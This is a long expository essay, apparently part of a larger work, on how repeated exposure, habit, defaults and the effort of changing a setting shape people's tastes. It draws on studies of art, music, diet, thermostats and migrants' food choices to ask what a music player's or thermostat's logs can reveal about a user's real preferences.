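Among focused listeners, liking for the most realistic music rose and then fell with repeated exposure. Among people who heard the music incidentally, liking only rose, and it rose more steeply the more realistic the music was.

Most music listening is incidental, as Szpunar and colleagues point out. Someone who plays an acoustic playlist while cooking dinner may grow steadily fonder of it, but someone who sits down to listen to the same playlist may tire of it within months. The music player usually can't detect which kind of listening is taking place.

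Liking fell after a few exposures in some experiments, but had not fallen after 80 or more in others. Zajonc and co-authors found in 1972 that liking for reproductions of artworks rose up to five showings and then dropped steadily, but found no such drop for photographs of men or nonsense syllables. Not every fall is satiation, a temporary drop in liking after repeated consumption that recovers with a break. To show satiation, an experimenter has to give people a break and ask them again, because a falling curve alone could equally mean that they have gone off the thing for good.

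### Whether people come to like the thing itself

Zajonc proposed that liking grows because people are wary of anything new and the wariness fades when nothing bad happens. To test this, Zajonc measured the electrical conductance of people's skin, which rises with arousal, while they saw nonsense words repeatedly. The response to a word shrank over the first seven or eight showings and then levelled off. On this account, the owner came to like the acoustic music more only because the initial wariness wore off, so the later reaction is probably a better guide to the owner's taste than the first. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne added boredom, which builds up with repetition until it outweighs the benefit of feeling safe, so liking would rise and then fall.

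Other psychologists think that familiar things are easier to process, and that people either enjoy the ease or mistake it for liking. Szpunar and colleagues describe two findings that suggest people mistake it for liking. People tended to choose familiar shapes when asked which shapes were brighter, and also when asked which were darker. In a 1980 experiment, people saw polygons five times each, for a thousandth of a second at a time. Later they preferred those polygons to new ones 60% of the time, but picked them out as familiar only 48% of the time, no better than guessing.

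If people mistake ease for liking, then the owner's new fondness for the acoustic tracks has little to do with acoustic music, and a year of accordion music might have had the same effect. The fondness should also shrink when people realise why a track feels easy to listen to. That fits the results for the note-counters, who remembered the sequences and liked them no better. But several newer studies have found that exposure has a smaller effect, or none, when people are unaware of it, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

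Mrkva and Van Boven (2020) argue in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure* that repetition makes a thing stand out from its surroundings. If so, liking should depend on how often people see something relative to everything else. They tested this by showing some images nine times and varying how often people saw the others. People liked these images more when the others appeared fewer than nine times, and less when the others appeared more than nine times. The absolute number of showings had no significant effect.

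Older data fit this too, although they come from separate experiments. On a scale from −3 to +3, people rated Chinese characters they had seen nine times at 0.77 when other characters in the slideshow appeared three times. The rating was 0.20 when the others appeared 81 times and −0.02 when they appeared 243 times.

A liking is weak evidence of a person's values if it depends on how often the person encounters the alternatives. If a music player repeats one song and plays every other song once, the owner may like that song because it is played more than the others. If the player began repeating other songs too, the owner's liking for the first song could drop, even though the owner had heard it just as often.

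### Cutting's Impressionists

All three explanations leave out the merits of what people see or hear. Some philosophers and psychologists of art have tried to find out whether merit also affects liking.

Cutting (2003) collected 66 matched pairs of Impressionist pictures and counted how often each picture was reproduced in books in the Cornell University libraries, finding 4,232 reproductions in 980 books. When 166 students saw the pairs, they preferred the more widely published picture 59% of the time. They said they recognised fewer than 3% of the pictures, and their preferences were not reliably related to what they recognised.

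The more widely published pictures may simply be better, and Cutting tried to rule this out in two ways. One was to test 63 children aged 6 to 9. They chose the more published picture 51% of the time, close to chance, and mostly seemed to like bright colours. Cutting attributes this to their lack of exposure, but they also haven't had time to develop much judgement about paintings, so the result doesn't separate exposure from quality.

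The classroom experiment is more convincing. At the start of 21 lectures on perception, Cutting showed slides of 51 of the pairs for about two seconds each, without comment. Over the course, students could see the less published picture in each pair four times and the more published one once. At the end, the 116 students present preferred the more published picture only 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the same pairs in the earlier class. A few extra seconds of viewing, at least 12 days before the test, had eliminated the preference for the more published pictures.

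These were different students in different years, so some of the gap could be due to differences between the classes. Cutting also concedes that quality could play a part alongside exposure, and the students became roughly indifferent rather than coming to favour the obscure pictures. Still, the quality of the pictures had not changed, so it can't explain the shift alone.

Cutting also suggests that exposure helps maintain the canon. Museums and publishers reproduce certain pictures, the public comes to like them, and the public's enthusiasm encourages museums and publishers to reproduce them again. Museums and publishers can be right about what the public currently likes, but they would be wrong to treat it as independent evidence that they chose the best pictures.

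### Whether bad paintings get worse

In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013) reasoned that if exposure alone forms taste, people should grow to like bad paintings too. They chose works by the American painter Thomas Kinkade as the bad art and little-known paintings by the Victorian artist John Everett Millais, with roughly similar subjects and colours, as the good art.

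According to *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), 57 students saw the paintings with varying frequency in classes over seven weeks. They then rated 60 pictures on a 10-point scale. The more often they had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it. Their liking for the Millais paintings did not change significantly. (The University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* quotes one of the authors as saying that people liked the Millais paintings more after exposure. If so, the rise was too small to rule out chance.)

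Meskin and colleagues think repeated exposure may have made the students' taste better informed by giving them time to notice the paintings' garish colours and hackneyed scenes. They compare the paintings to a badly made pint of ale, which might pass at the first sip but not after a few drinks. If the same applies to music, an owner who still likes a song after 50 plays has given better evidence of its worth to them than an owner who liked it on the first play.

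The experiment doesn't quite establish that. The philosophers picked Kinkade largely on their own judgement and that of hostile critics. In a blog post about the experiment, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) explain that they also considered another painter of supposedly bad pictures, but dropped those pictures after coming to like them more. They reasoned that they should have come to like truly bad pictures less. But if a painting can't count as bad once people come to like it more, the theory becomes very hard to refute.

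Another possibility is that repetition makes people dislike anything that starts out unpleasant. The conference poster *Mere Exposure Leads to Less Liking for Negative Stimuli* (Pestonji-Dixon, Graf and Tran, 2019) reports lower liking for negative images that people saw only subliminally, and people could hardly have been studying the quality of those. Meskin and colleagues reply that the Kinkade paintings were not "negative" in the sense psychologists usually mean. Mrkva and Van Boven instead propose that repetition makes a painting stand out, which makes people's opinions of it more extreme, whether good or bad.

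A further test would be whether the students' liking also fell for Kinkades they had hardly seen. Someone who has learned what is wrong with a painter's style should like all of that painter's pictures less. The students' liking fell more for the pictures they saw more often, which suggests that at least part of the change was specific to particular pictures. That fits overfamiliarity about as well as it fits learning.

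Cutting and Meskin's group could both be right. Exposure might decide which paintings people prefer when the paintings are of similar quality, as it seems to have done at Cornell, while a large enough difference in quality would still affect their preferences. Meskin's group considers this reading of Cutting's results.

Recent work suggests the effect is weaker for art than for characters and polygons. Smith showed people abstract paintings repeatedly and found that repetition did not make them like the paintings more or feel more moved by them. Three showings left people less moved. In another experiment, repeated viewing made people more likely to think that AI-generated art was by a human, but Smith did not find this effect again when repeating the experiment with a large sample.

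Personal memories, however, were associated with strong reactions. In Smith's first study, people rated paintings as nearly a point more moving on a 5-point scale when the paintings reminded them of something in their own lives. In a later study, people who had to come up with a memory for every painting gave lower ratings than people whose memories arose unprompted. If music works similarly, an owner may treasure a track because of who was in the kitchen when it came on. The player supplied the track, but how often it played the track would matter little.

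Experiments with music give more direct evidence of learning. PsyPost's *Psychological and neurobiological foundations of musical pleasure illuminated by new research* describes one in which Chinese and American listeners heard a kind of music unfamiliar to both groups. The more often people had heard a melody, the more their liking depended on its departures from what they expected. People need some grasp of how a kind of music works before it can surprise them, so these listeners had apparently learned something about the music itself.

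### Less salt and less sugar

Diet experiments run longer than most experiments with pictures, and researchers can measure separately how strong something tastes and how pleasant it is. In a 1982 study by Bertino, Beauchamp and Engelman, young adults kept to a low-sodium diet for five months. Salted crackers came to taste saltier to them, and the amount of salt they found most pleasant in soup and crackers fell. The same researchers later found that people who put extra salt on their food came to prefer more of it, while people who swallowed the extra salt as tablets did not. The shift therefore seems to depend on tasting the salt rather than on how much sodium is in the body.

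Liking for sweetness has not followed the same pattern. Wise and colleagues (2016) had people replace much of the sugar in their diet for three months. By the third month, they rated puddings as about 40% sweeter than a control group did, but no more or less pleasant. In the Sweet Tooth Trial (2025), 180 adults spent six months on diets with few, a moderate number or many sweet-tasting foods. Afterwards, the three groups did not differ in their liking for sweetness.

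How intense something tastes can therefore change without changing how much people like it, much as southern Chinese people could find their homes cool and still be comfortable in them. A designer can't assume that low exposure will lower the preferred level just because it changes how things taste. These trials also don't show that salt preferences are malleable and sugar preferences fixed, since they used different foods and lasted for different lengths of time. A change in liking would be hard to identify from a shopping log, because someone who buys less sugar for a year may have lost the taste for it, or may like it as much as ever and be sticking to a diet.

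### People are poor at predicting their own tastes

Asking people what they expect to like may not solve this problem, because they can be poor at predicting how their tastes will change. For *Predicting a Changing Taste* (1992), Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell asked people to predict how their liking for small experiences, such as eating plain yogurt or ice cream or hearing a piece of music, would change if they repeated them daily for about a week. Their tastes did change, but their predictions had almost no relationship with the actual changes.

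These experiments were short and involved minor pleasures, and people may be better at predicting how they will feel about things they have lived with before. But the pleasures a music service provides are minor too. If the player's owner had to predict in January whether a year of acoustic music would make them like it more or tire of it, their answer would probably be sincere but of little use. The owner can report more reliably what they like now, although that doesn't explain how they came to like it.

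### Three patterns that a log can confuse

Growing familiarity and learned appreciation would both lead a listener to play a track more and more often. If the plays then tail off, the listener may be sated, or may have noticed the song's faults, as Meskin's students perhaps did with Kinkade's paintings. Learned appreciation has the least certain time course. Zajonc mentions a 1924 study in which students heard classical and jazz records once a week for 25 weeks. They came to like the classical records more, but their liking for the jazz records did not change. That could be learning, but Zajonc also warns that in many of these early studies the teacher ran the experiment and students could hear each other's opinions.

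The table sets out the likely time courses. Nobody has followed all three patterns in the same listeners, so the comparisons are approximate.

| Pattern | Time course | After a break | What a log may show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing familiarity | Quickest over the first few exposures, often levelling off after about ten | Can last for weeks, as in Cutting's classes | More plays and fewer skips, which look like a taste the person always had |
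| Satiation | Begins after anything from a few exposures to dozens, and sometimes not at all, and may come sooner with close attention | Liking recovers | More skips, which look like a lasting dislike |
| Learned appreciation | Probably weeks or months, as the person notices more | Should mostly last, and may extend to similar works | More plays, which look the same as growing familiarity unless the person also seeks out similar works |

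## Habit, defaults and effort as reasons people keep what they have

Suppose the owner has played the same acoustic playlist on 60 evenings in a row. The owner may have liked this music just as much from the start. Each evening may instead have strengthened the taste and made the same choice more likely the next day. Or the owner may not care much for the playlist but keep playing it because it starts at the press of a button and finding something else takes effort.

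The record of plays looks the same under each of these explanations while the playlist remains available, but the owner's behaviour would differ if the service withdrew the playlist. An owner with a lasting taste would look for similar music. One with a habit would miss the playlist badly for a while and then get over it, and one who was only avoiding effort would play whatever came up instead.

### Telling a person's history from their taste

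Past consumption can itself affect what people choose now. Economists call this state dependence and distinguish it from lasting differences between people. James Heckman worked out how to tell the two apart in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981), using data on married women's employment. Women who had worked in the past were more likely to work later, either because working had raised their wages or changed their preferences, or because some women were more inclined to work in every year.

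Heckman explains the difference with urns of red and black balls. Each woman draws a ball from her own urn every year and works that year if the ball is red. Suppose the urns contain different mixtures and the women always put the ball back. A woman's past draws then help to predict her next one, because they roughly indicate what is in her urn, but drawing doesn't change the mixture. Now suppose all the urns start the same and a woman adds an extra red ball whenever she draws a red one. Working one year then makes her more likely to work the next, which Heckman calls true state dependence.

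Analysts can easily mistake lasting differences between people for state dependence. Say half of a music service's listeners play acoustic music on 90% of evenings and the other half on 10%, whatever they did the night before. Of the listeners who played it last night, 82% will play it tonight, compared with 18% of those who didn't. An analyst who pooled the listeners might conclude that playing acoustic music once makes people far more likely to play it again, even though no listener's habits have changed.

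The remedy is to follow the same people over time and compare each person with their own average. In the example, someone who plays acoustic music on 90% of evenings does so just as often after a night off, so the apparent effect disappears. This method needs a fairly long record for each person, and it can still mislead when tastes drift for unrelated reasons. In Heckman's urn model of this case, someone swaps a few balls at random each year, regardless of what the woman drew. Similarly, a listener who plays sad songs for a month after a bereavement would show a run of similar choices even though the first sad song did not cause the rest.

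In Heckman's data, past work affected later work among women past their childbearing years, and the effect was weaker among younger women. Methods that accounted poorly for differences between women greatly overstated this effect. Pakes, Porter and colleagues, in *Unobserved Heterogeneity, State Dependence, and Health Plan Choices*, found a similar problem with health insurance. People often keep the same plan from year to year, and with standard methods, much of this looks like reluctance to switch. When the researchers allowed for each person's lasting tastes for particular plans and looked at who switched when the plans changed, they inferred much less reluctance.

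Some economists doubt that we can separate the effects of past experience from other unobserved differences between people. A history of the idea, *Individual Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (2014), ends with the "disturbing conclusion" that we can't. That seems too pessimistic when something outside the person's control changes their circumstances, as an experiment does, but it may be about right for an ordinary log of plays or thermostat settings.

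Heckman's definition of state dependence covers changes in a person's preferences and in the prices or constraints they face, so it includes both habits and switching costs. An interruption can help distinguish the two. If the owner's playlist fails to load for a week and the player starts another one, an owner with a habit would go back to the old playlist once it was available. An owner who had kept it only to avoid the effort of switching would probably stay with the new one, since going back would now take effort.

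### How a habit can make a small benefit hard to give up

One simple way to model habit is to measure consumption against what the person is used to:

satisfaction = consumption − 0.8 × habit level

The habit level slowly catches up with consumption. A household that has run its air conditioning for 10 hours a week for years also has a habit level of 10, so its satisfaction is 10 − 8 = 2. The table shows what happens if it moves to 20 hours and later returns to 10.

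| Stage | Hours a week | Habit level | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled at 10 hours | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Just after moving to 20 | 20 | 10 | 12 |
| Settled at 20 hours | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Just after going back to 10 | 10 | 20 | −6 |
| Settled at 10 hours again | 10 | 10 | 2 |

In the long run, the household's satisfaction is only 2 higher with 20 hours than with 10. But going back to 10 hours lowers it by 10 at first, from 4 to −6. If the habit level closes a tenth of the gap each month, satisfaction stays below zero for more than a year. Someone who judged the value of the extra hours by how hard the household fought to keep them would put their lasting benefit at five times its actual size. The household's delight on first getting them would be just as misleading, because satisfaction also rises by 10 then.

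This version of the model explains why going back hurts, but not why habit would change anyone's choices, because the extra 10 hours add 10 to satisfaction whatever the household is used to. For habit to affect choices, a shortfall has to hurt more than an equal surplus pleases. Suppose anything below zero counts double. A household used to 10 hours still gains 10 by moving up, but one used to 20 hours now loses 16 by going back, from 4 to −12. If the extra hours cost money worth 12 units of satisfaction, and both households think only about the present, the first won't buy them and the second won't give them up, even though the households have the same tastes, face the same price and differ only in their past.

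The model is too simple to forecast with. Nobody has measured the 0.8 for air conditioning, and real habits may fade faster or slower than they form. The model does fit the finding that northerners who moved to southern China seemed to take years to accept unheated homes, though those data had other explanations too.

### Whether the person saw it coming

In their 1988 theory of rational addiction, Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy interpreted habits differently. They assumed that people know how consuming something now will change what they want later, and take it up only if the benefits over time outweigh the harms. On this view, a smoker foresaw the craving and judged the cigarettes worth having anyway.

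That could happen to the household in the simple version of the model if the extra hours cost 3 a month. Once the household has settled at 20 hours, it gains 2 a month from them and pays 3, so it loses 1. But in the early months, before the habit catches up, it gets extra satisfaction that adds up to 80. A household that cares only about the next five years comes out about 20 ahead, and would sensibly choose the 20 hours even if it knew exactly how they would affect it. A household planning for the next 20 years would refuse. One that never thinks beyond this month would accept, and its air conditioning log would look just like that of the household with the five-year plan.

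Economists have tried to detect foresight by looking at how people react to news about the future. Someone who foresees a habit should cut down when the government announces a tax rise, before the price changes. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi found in 2001 that evidence on smoking was consistent with this. But in 2004 Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst showed that the usual tests, applied to aggregate data, tend to indicate addiction where there is none, for example to milk. The philosopher Jon Elster objects that many addicts are torn about their addiction and want help controlling it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they willingly planned it.

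If people foresee their habits, then taking one up is a kind of consent to it, and a strong attachment later is not a concern. Otherwise, the attachment mostly shows what happened to them. The owner of the music player seems unlikely to have foreseen the habit. People in Kahneman and Snell's experiments could hardly predict how a week of yogurt would change their liking for it, and the owner never chose a year of acoustic music.

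### Migrants who keep their brands and their food

Economists can study the effects of past consumption without running an experiment by comparing people who have moved with lifelong residents, who can shop in the same supermarket at the same prices. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012) combined Americans' life histories with their purchases of packaged goods. Where people had lived affected which brands they bought now, and the effect was very persistent. Brand preferences accounted for 40% of the variation in brands' market shares between places.

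Effort can't explain much of this, since it's no harder to pick up a different jar from the same shelf. The shopper might have to think about whether an unfamiliar brand is any good, but only once or twice. So past experience seems to shape tastes themselves, at least for products that are often much alike. Bronnenberg and colleagues also conclude that these preferences make it hard for new brands to enter a market. An early leader can therefore stay ahead because people got used to it. Its sales would then be poor evidence that shoppers would have preferred it if all the brands had arrived together.

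People can keep preferring familiar foods even when this leaves them less well nourished. During the Bengal famine of 1943, the authorities sent wheat and millet to people who normally ate rice, and an official inquiry later found wheat rotting in stores because few people wanted it. Atkin (2016), in *The Caloric Costs of Culture*, quotes the inquiry and asks how much nutrition people in India give up for the food they are used to. Atkin uses surveys of about 240,000 households from 1983 and 1987–88, which recorded purchases of 169 foods and whether anyone in the household had moved from another state. Nearly two-thirds of the households were eating fewer calories than the official norm.

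Migrants bought more of the foods typical of their home states than their neighbours did, and got 1.6% fewer calories on average for the same spending on food. The gap varied widely, because some migrants' favourite foods were cheap in their new villages. It was 7.2% among households where both husband and wife had migrated and their home state's typical diet gave fewer calories per rupee in the new village than the local diet did. Among undernourished households in that position, it was still 5.3%.

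Atkin argues that the gap did not arise because migrants were unfamiliar with the local foods or didn't know how to cook them. It did not fade with time, even though 41% of the migrant households had moved at least 20 years earlier. Women usually bought and cooked the food, so a lack of know-how should have mattered most when only the wife was a migrant, but the gap was larger when only the husband was. Atkin infers that the husbands had more say over what the family ate.

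A gap that lasts for 20 years is consistent with the habit model, in which people eventually get used to new things if they consume them. A family that keeps buying rice has no chance to get used to wheat, much as the newcomers to Southampton could heat their rooms to the temperatures they were used to. The food study also can't separate the effect of past eating from the effects of religion, family feeling or pride in where one comes from, and Atkin treats the preferences as culture rather than as private habit. Someone who goes hungry to eat the food of home may have a good reason, which makes the preference look more like a value than like inertia.

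Still, the migrants bought somewhat less of their favourite foods where those foods were the worst value, so most were probably weighing food they liked against calories and knew what they were giving up. They may have underestimated how much poor nutrition would harm their health later.

### Moving the default

A default is the option that applies unless the person changes it. Experimenters can assign defaults at random, which is much easier than varying people's past experience. Brown, Johnstone and colleagues (2013) did this for six weeks of winter in an OECD office building, in *Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees*. Employees could set their own thermostats, but the researchers varied the default temperature.

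When the default thermostat setting was 1 °C lower, the chosen setting was 0.38 °C lower on average. Brown and colleagues attribute 65% of that, or about 0.25 °C, to what the occupants did. People who had adjusted their thermostats more often before the experiment were less affected. Cutting the default by 1 °C lowered the chosen settings more than cutting it by 2 °C, presumably because the colder offices prompted people to turn the heating up. If so, the employees who left the smaller cut alone may not have been bothered enough to act, which doesn't mean they had come to like a cooler office. A controller that changed the temperature in small steps could exploit this.

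Nelson-Poteet (2025), in *Nudgeable, to a Degree*, tried something similar in 566 rooms at the University of Delaware, most of them shared by two students. The heating came on below 72 °F (22.2 °C) and the cooling above 75 °F (23.9 °C). Students could shift both limits up or down by up to 3 °F (1.7 °C). Without telling them, university staff reset the thermostats remotely at about six in the morning. Staff gave some rooms a default shift of −3 °F from the start, and lowered the default in others from 0 by 1 °F a week, reaching −3 °F in the fourth week. In each of these groups, they reset half of the rooms every weekday and the other half only on Tuesdays and Thursdays. They set the control rooms to 0 only once, before the experiment began.

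The table gives the average shift in °F. Week 0 is the few days after staff set every room to 0. The effect is the change in a group's average since week 0, minus the change in the control rooms.

| Default | Resets | Week 0 | Week 4 | Effect in week 4 | Rooms at the default throughout week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual cut to −3 | Twice a week | −1.04 | −2.86 | −0.98 | 86% |
| Gradual cut to −3 | Every weekday | −0.59 | −2.91 | −1.47 | 84% |
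| Straight to −3 | Twice a week | −1.03 | −2.91 | −1.03 | 85% |
| Straight to −3 | Every weekday | −1.00 | −2.84 | −0.99 | 78% |
| 0 (control) | None | −0.86 | −1.71 | – | 25% |

By week 4 the four groups had almost identical settings, so there is little sign that a gradual change worked better than a sudden one, or frequent resets better than occasional ones. The gradual cut with daily resets seems to have had the largest effect, mostly because those rooms started out warmer. Two weeks after the resets stopped, the effects were still between −0.8 and −1.1 °F.

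The last column makes the students look more passive than they were. Students in the control rooms turned their thermostats down without prompting, by 1.7 °F on average, so the default changed the setting in a direction many of them already favoured. The thermostats also couldn't go below −3, so some of the rooms at the default may have belonged to students who wanted them colder still.

The better evidence comes from the first week, when the gradual groups still had a default of 0. The default kept their settings 0.6 to 0.75 °F warmer than those of the control rooms, after allowing for where each group started. Similar students in the same buildings therefore accepted a warmer setting when the default was warm and a cooler one when it was cool, so the settings can't all have shown what they liked best.

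### Effort, ignorance and other people

Nelson-Poteet then surveyed the students, and 235 of 1,147 replied in full. More than four in five said they would adjust their room's temperature more often if it were easier, for example with an app. About two-thirds said other people's comfort affected whether they touched the thermostat. Effort was mentioned by 37% of respondents. The thesis reports this as 21%, which is a share of all the boxes ticked.

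Many students didn't understand the system. About a quarter had not known how to change the temperature in their rooms. In answer to another question, 27% said they thought their thermostat was faulty and a further 45% weren't sure, although staff checked every room and found no broken thermostats. One student in an earlier pilot had tried the thermostat once, decided it didn't work and never touched it again.

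The resets may have contributed to this. A student who turns the heating up at night and finds the change gone in the morning could reasonably conclude that the thermostat is broken. Among respondents in the rooms with resets, 30% thought it was, compared with 21% in the control rooms. With so few respondents, the difference could be due to chance. If the effect is real, it would be a problem for any automatic system, because people would stop making the corrections the system needs to learn from.

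Other explanations fit the evidence less well. Just over half of the respondents regarded the default as a recommended temperature, but the thermostats in their rooms were adjusted only slightly less often than the rest, 3.3 times against 3.7 over the experiment. Students had not just forgotten about the thermostat either, since those in only 43 of 156 rooms changed the setting in the days after the survey reminded them of it.

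These answers come from a fifth of the students, and people don't always know why they failed to do something. In shared rooms, the person who answered the survey may not have been the one who used the thermostat. The importance of other people's comfort is also uncertain, since the OECD's working paper on its own experiment reports no sign that people in shared offices behaved differently from people in single ones.

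*Why information matters more than temperature rules* (2025), a survey by Corvinus University of Budapest, supports the idea that effort matters. Researchers asked 266 students what temperature they would set at home over the coming weeks, and told some of them to assume a default of 18 °C. The default alone made no meaningful difference. Reading a summary of health advice on safe indoor temperatures lowered the average choice from 21.5 to 20.5 °C. Naming another temperature in a questionnaire takes no more effort than naming the default, so effort gave students no reason to choose 18 °C. However, the default may also have had no effect because it was far below the temperature they wanted, or because the choice was hypothetical.

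Even a very small effort can deter people from changing what they have. *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior*, by Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, reports a large randomised trial of an electricity tariff whose price varied with the time of day. Far more households ended up on the tariff if the company enrolled them automatically than if they had to sign up, although leaving took only a phone call or a few clicks. Having to think about tariffs at all probably deters people more than the clicking does. People feel heat and cold without having to think, so a bad temperature default should be harder to ignore than a bad tariff.

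There is some evidence of this from Delaware too. Nelson-Poteet had to abandon a warm-weather pilot after a week because so many students complained to the university's facilities department about the temperature of their rooms. A system that learned only from thermostat adjustments would not have received those complaints.

### When changing the setting is easy

Households with smart thermostats can and do change the temperature from bed. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in which 1,385 Californian households that had volunteered were randomly assigned either to receive a free smart thermostat or to keep their old one. Over 18 months, the smart thermostats had no significant effect on electricity or gas use, although engineers had predicted savings.

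According to the thermostats' records, nearly all the households that installed one set up a schedule, most of them on the first day. The schedules were thrifty, averaging about 64 °F (18 °C) for heating and about 79 °F (26 °C) for cooling. But the households overrode them 1.7 times a day on average, usually to make the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer. Brandon and colleagues think these overrides cancelled out the savings from the schedules. Households that programmed more settings than usual used at least 8% less gas than the control group, but they may have been thriftier anyway.

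In Delaware, students in the control rooms adjusted their thermostats about once a fortnight. The Californians' app was presumably one reason for the difference, but they also had whole houses to manage and daily routines that changed, and their schedules weren't always meant to be final. Some households set the heating to about 55 °F (13 °C) in the morning, which in effect turned it off, and overrode it whenever they got home, so these overrides don't mean that the schedule was wrong.

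Others seem to have wanted to save energy when they wrote the schedule and to be warm when they overrode it. A learner that followed the schedule would keep the house at 18 °C, while one that followed the overrides would make it warmer. Both come from the household's own actions, so more behavioural data wouldn't settle which to follow. Convenience alone doesn't determine how often people override, though, since the households that Wietelman and co-authors studied rarely did so when electricity was expensive.

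### What an untouched setting is evidence of

When people leave a setting alone, it shows at most that changing it didn't seem worth the trouble. The more trouble a change would be, the more they could dislike the setting and still leave it. Someone who leaves the heating at 19 °C with the app open can't mind it much, but someone who would have to get up or argue with a roommate could mind it a good deal more. A student who believes the thermostat is broken could mind it to any degree, since pressing the buttons would seem pointless however uncomfortable the room was.

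Changing the default can show how large the trouble is. Suppose that a researcher sets some homes to 19 °C and others to 21 °C at random, and that 80% of the first group stay at 19 °C while 40% of the second group turn the heating down to it. Use the choice model from earlier, with β = 1, an effort cost k for changing the setting, and D for how much more people value 19 °C than 21 °C. Effort favours 19 °C in the first group and counts against it in the second, so

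D + k = ln(80/20) = 1.39

D − k = ln(40/60) = −0.41

This gives D = 0.49 and k = 0.90. If neither temperature were the default, about 62% of people would choose 19 °C. A learner with data from only the first group that ignored effort would have estimated 80%.

The calculation assumes that effort is the same in both directions and that everyone knows how to change the setting. It measures what people prefer at the time. If a researcher left the defaults in place for a year, the people at 19 °C might get used to it, and D would then differ between the groups. Measuring D in the first week and again after a year would show whether that had happened, provided the homes in the two groups were otherwise alike.

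Without an experiment, a person's earlier behaviour gives some evidence of why they leave a setting alone. The owner of the silent house adjusted the thermostat often in the first weeks, so ignorance isn't why it has gone untouched since. The employees who used to adjust their thermostats a lot were also the least affected by the OECD's defaults, which suggests that leaving a setting alone is better evidence of preference when the person has often changed it before. But the owner may still be cold and unwilling to get up, or may have adapted. If the house happened to be at 21 °C one evening and the owner turned it down to 19 °C, that would be better evidence of the owner's current preference than another hundred evenings of leaving the thermostat alone, though it would not show whether a year at 19 °C had created the preference.

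## When people come to want what is available

Suppose a music player never includes opera in what it plays, and after a year its owner no longer wants any. Habit and the effort of switching can explain why people keep what they have, but not why this owner lost interest in something they never had. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether such an adaptive preference should count for less than other preferences, and about how to tell it apart from an ordinary change of mind.

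### Elster's fox

In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about the problem this creates for utilitarians, who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, keeping the fox away from the grapes does not make it worse off, since it no longer wants them. But it lost interest only because the grapes were out of reach, so its lack of interest can hardly justify keeping them there.

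A fox who simply stops wanting ripe grapes is harder to criticise than one who wrongly believes they are sour, because the first has made no mistake. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, distinguishes the thin theory of rationality, which is economists' usual concern with consistent choices, from the broad theory, which concerns whether the wants and beliefs are themselves rational. Elster's complaint belongs to the broad theory.

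Elster had a narrow process in mind. As LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains, it happens unconsciously and relieves the discomfort of wanting something unattainable. Elster separated it from several other ways in which wants change:

- Learning: someone who tries opera and finds it dull has a reason not to want it, and the reason still holds when tickets become cheap. Sour grapes should reverse once the option returns.
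- Character planning: Stoics and Buddhists train themselves to want less. They act on a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have. Elster thought that character planners tend to find more good in what they have, while people with sour grapes run down what they lack.
- Manipulation: one person changes another's wants on purpose. Nobody set out to change the fox's.
- Addiction: the pull comes from a particular thing, such as nicotine, more than from the range of options.

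The music service fits none of these neatly. Its engineers decided what the player would offer, but they presumably didn't mean to put anyone off opera, so this isn't manipulation in Elster's sense.

If the owner now picks acoustic music over opera, the choice alone can't show which of the two has changed in value. Comparing each with silence, which was always available, would help. The owner should be willing to give up more than before to have acoustic music instead of silence if they have grown fonder of it, but not if they only like opera less.

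### A cold flat and a missing opera

Elster's distinctions suggest three tests for an adaptive preference: whether a lack of options caused it without the person noticing, whether it would reverse if the options returned, and whether the person was free to do otherwise. These tests can be applied to a lifelong Shanghai resident who is comfortable in a flat at 10 °C, and to a listener who no longer wants opera.

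The cause is fairly clear in the flat because residents had no district heating, and they probably know that they are used to the cold. But someone who grew up there may never have wanted a warmer home, in which case no earlier want has shrunk. The listener once wanted opera and probably never noticed its absence. A wish can fade because nothing reminds the person of it, without the discomfort that Elster thought drives sour grapes.

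Reversal is hard to test because adaptation and learning can produce the same change. In the Chinese survey, southerners who had moved north looked back on southern homes as uncomfortable, unlike those who had stayed. Their contentment may have faded because they had a better option, or they may have learned what a warm home is like. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to follow them back south. If they grew content with the cold again, their contentment had adapted to their options both times. If they never did, they had probably learned something, although it might take years to find out.

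To test the listener's taste, it would be better to offer opera once, prominently, and see whether they take it up than to put it back in the playlists for a month. Repeated exposure can create a liking as well as revive one.

Under Elster's own test of freedom, if someone wants to do a thing and knows that they are free to do it or not, necessity can't have shaped the want. Many residents of Shanghai could buy a heater, at a price. The survey's analysis excluded southerners with proper heating, so it also left out many whose discontent had led them to act. The listener could find an opera in seconds and so passes the test easily, even though the wish faded because of what the player offered. The Delaware students who wrongly believed that their thermostats were broken were not free in Elster's sense, because the test requires people to know that they have the option.

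The tests can therefore give conflicting results for the same person. They were also designed for unavailable options, whereas automatic systems mostly make options less visible.

### Contentment under deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen was concerned with people who have very little but say they are satisfied. Someone who has no hope of better conditions may learn to take pleasure in small things, so a measure of happiness or satisfied desire will understate how badly off they are. Sen cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers, but hardly any of the widows, described their health as poor or indifferent, although the widows were if anything more deprived.

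The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives similar examples from India. Women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh were malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water, but did not see this as a wrong until a government programme encouraged them to discuss it. Sen and Nussbaum both conclude that governments should look at what people can do and be, such as whether they can read or be healthy, not only at how satisfied they are. Nussbaum adds that people who gain these abilities rarely want to give them up.

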